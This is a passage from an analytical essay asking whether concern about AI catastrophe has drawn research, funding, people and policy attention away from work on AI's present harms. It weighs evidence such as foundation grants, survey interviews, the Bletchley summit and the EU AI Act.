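In their later paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to measure how similar the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers were to those of 1,770 ethics papers over time. The two sets have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have become more like the typical ethics paper. If concern about catastrophe were drawing ethicists away from their subject, one would expect the ethics papers to have changed more. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may simply be making all abstracts sound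 the same.

Ethics and safety research still differ greatly. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing or judging it, which safety researchers almost never do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the "responsible AI divide" partly as a struggle over attention and funding, and distinguish four ways of dealing with it. The two sides can attack each other, ignore each other, share a conference while talking past each other, or look for common problems without hiding their disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last. However, they did not analyze funding, and they list whether some funders encourage the hostility as an open question.

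### Money

The gap in funding is much easier to demonstrate than any diversion of money. If concern about catastrophe had diverted money from organisations that work on present harms, their grants should have fallen, or grown more slowly, after the warnings of spring 2023. The table shows grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of this work.

| Recipient | Funder | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
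|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Ford | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

Each of these grants was worth more per year in 2023 than in 2021, and the annual value of the Algorithmic Justice League's grant almost quadrupled. The league also received $500,000 from MacArthur in 2023. DAIR's case is less clear because MacArthur had also given it $1 million in 2021. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. Even so, the critics' worst fears did not come true that year.

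The sums were still small compared with other AI safety funding. The three 2023 grants in the table and MacArthur's $500,000 total about $3.3 million. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave nearly that much to one organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

Foundations then made larger pledges. On 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI safety summit opened, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms and related problems, but gave no deadline. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. That is about $100 million a year, compared with an estimated $550 million for AI safety in 2025.

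This comparison is rough. Humanity AI also covers education and culture, and the estimate for AI safety includes guesses. Neither total includes the salaries of professors who study fairness, or what civil-rights groups spend from their own budgets. But a gap of more than five to one is too large for these problems to explain, and forecasts for AI safety in 2026 are far higher than the 2025 estimate.

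Most of the money spent on AI safety probably would not otherwise have gone to work on AI's current harms. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna lost interest in AI catastrophe, the other causes they fund, such as global health, would be most likely to gain. People who need malaria nets may have a better claim to the money than DAIR does. That is a serious objection to spending so much on AI safety, but it differs from Gebru's.

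Even a small diversion could still do a lot of damage. If just 1 percent of the $550 million would otherwise have gone to groups such as DAIR, those groups lost $5.5 million in 2025, more than all the 2023 grants described above. Nobody has measured this percentage. It could be negative, meaning that these groups gained money, because attention to the summit gave the ten philanthropies a good occasion to promise money to address present harms.

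Concern about catastrophe is more likely to divert money from other work where a budget is fixed. When the National Science Foundation sets money aside for AI safety, it cannot spend that money on other research. A company with one budget for all harms faces a similar choice. The best test would be to compare such budgets before and after they began to cover catastrophic risks, but companies rarely publish theirs in enough detail.

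Researchers' impressions are consistent with unequal funding. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together. Interviewees liked the idea of the conference but felt that safety still dominated it. An academic who works on AI governance said, "The safety groups have money and presence." This was one person's view of one event, but the funding totals suggest that the academic was right about the money.

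The survey shows less of a contrast. Bo and colleagues asked how much a lack of funding had limited respondents' research with human subjects, on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical researchers averaged 2.1, and those who study AI's social effects averaged 2.2. These groups do not correspond exactly to safety and ethics researchers, and the question covered only one kind of research, but a shortage of money evidently did not affect only people who study present harms.

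Some research on present harms is also expensive. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 study of people working with AI but could not run it after losing a grant. A funder that wants many papers for its money will prefer computational work, whether or not it is concerned about extinction.

### People

Whether recruiting people to work on AI catastrophe draws them away from AI ethics depends on what they would have done otherwise. The best-documented recruits were mostly heading elsewhere. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance, Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon, and Gabriel Mukobi had mainly been concerned with animal welfare. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a student who joins AI safety is not necessarily a loss to AI ethics.

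Students who do want to study AI's social effects often face a different obstacle, according to interviews by Bo and colleagues. One doctoral student had an adviser who only wanted to improve on benchmarks and "achieve AGI". The student planned to quietly include the social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee's mentors opposed work with human subjects. A third, who does theoretical research, avoided such studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research".

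In these cases the competition came from mainstream computer science and its ideas about prestige. The interviews cannot show how common this is. The choice of interviewees also favours the case made by defenders of AI safety, because Bo and colleagues interviewed people who were still researching the social effects of AI. They would have missed anyone who gave up that work after a weekend retreat about AI extinction risk.

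Diversion seems most plausible among students who want to reduce the harm AI does but have not yet decided which harm to work on. At a university with an AI safety group, such a student may find free dinners, mentors and a route to a paid fellowship. If nothing similar exists for investigating hiring software, the student may choose AI safety without ever comparing the two. This would matter most at the elite universities where the groups have been strongest. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown how often diversion happens.

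Tracking what rejected fellowship applicants did next would help here too. If many had gone into work on discrimination or labour rights, the critics would have good evidence that AI safety takes people from those subjects.

Researchers don't have to see the two concerns as rivals. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, respondents rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks, and rated biased decisions as more imminent. People who take both dangers seriously may divide their limited time between them.

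### Policy

Nobody can observe which laws governments would have passed without the 2023 warnings about AI catastrophe. The next best evidence is whether those warnings pushed present harms out of summits and laws, delayed rules on those harms, or led to rules on both present harms and catastrophic risks. That evidence differs somewhat between Britain, the United States and the European Union.

The critics' best example is the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The risk of extinction from AI had already come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

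The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. This is a fair reason to hold a narrow summit, provided that somebody does the other work. Britain did so in one area with its Online Safety Act, which became law six days before the summit and made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent, the kind of abuse Kamala Harris described that week. Parliament had been working on the bill since well before the alarm about AI catastrophe, so the summit neither produced nor hindered this rule.

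Concern about catastrophe was the main reason for holding the Bletchley summit, so without that concern there would most likely have been no summit. The summit probably displaced few international meetings about bias. It may still have taken ministers' and officials' time away from domestic rules. A proper test would compare what the same officials were working on before and after the government took up the subject of catastrophe.

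A British House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also argues that even a focus on immediate harms does not adequately describe what AI may do to people in poorer countries, a complaint that neither side of the debate has answered well.

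President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed warnings of AI catastrophe, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the safety of powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had argued that month that focusing on hypothetical harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". Yet she called the order "quite comprehensive", and its critics generally objected to its enforcement or scope rather than saying it ignored present harms.

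President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its provisions on both discrimination and powerful models. In this case, the greater threat to rules on present harms came from a government that wanted fewer rules of both kinds.

Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, elections and privacy between June and November 2023, so alarm about AI catastrophe had not made them forget these subjects. But introducing a bill takes little work. The hours that committees and their staff spent on each subject would be better evidence, because a trade-off would show up there first.

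The EU's AI Act covers both older worries about AI and the newer one about catastrophe. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before the newer worry spread, with strict duties for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa. The final law of 2024 kept duties of this kind and added rules for general-purpose models, including extra ones for models that could pose "systemic risk".

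The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule in August 2025, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. A critic could reasonably say that the people whom hiring software treats unfairly are the ones who have to wait. The Commission, however, said that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Blaming the delay on concern about catastrophe would require evidence that this concern diverted the staff or political effort needed to finish those standards.

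| Resource | Best evidence | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi | No consistent loss for present harms | Participants read a few headlines and did not have to give anything up |
| News coverage | Ranking of AI risks in news from 27 countries | Present harms get more coverage than extinction | No comparison with coverage before the warnings |
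| Research | Networks mapped by Roytburg and Miller, and papers compared by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Separate fields, with safety papers moving closer to ethics | Neither tracks posts or grants |
| Money | Foundation grants before and after spring 2023 | Most of the grants compared grew, but the gap with AI safety is very large | Unknown what the safety donors would otherwise have funded |
| People | Individual careers, and interviews by Bo and colleagues | Unclear, with little sign of recruits leaving AI ethics | Hand-picked cases, and nobody followed those who switched |
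| Policy | Bletchley summit, US executive order and EU AI Act | Present harms lost space at the summit but stayed in the order and the Act | No way to see which rules governments would otherwise have made |
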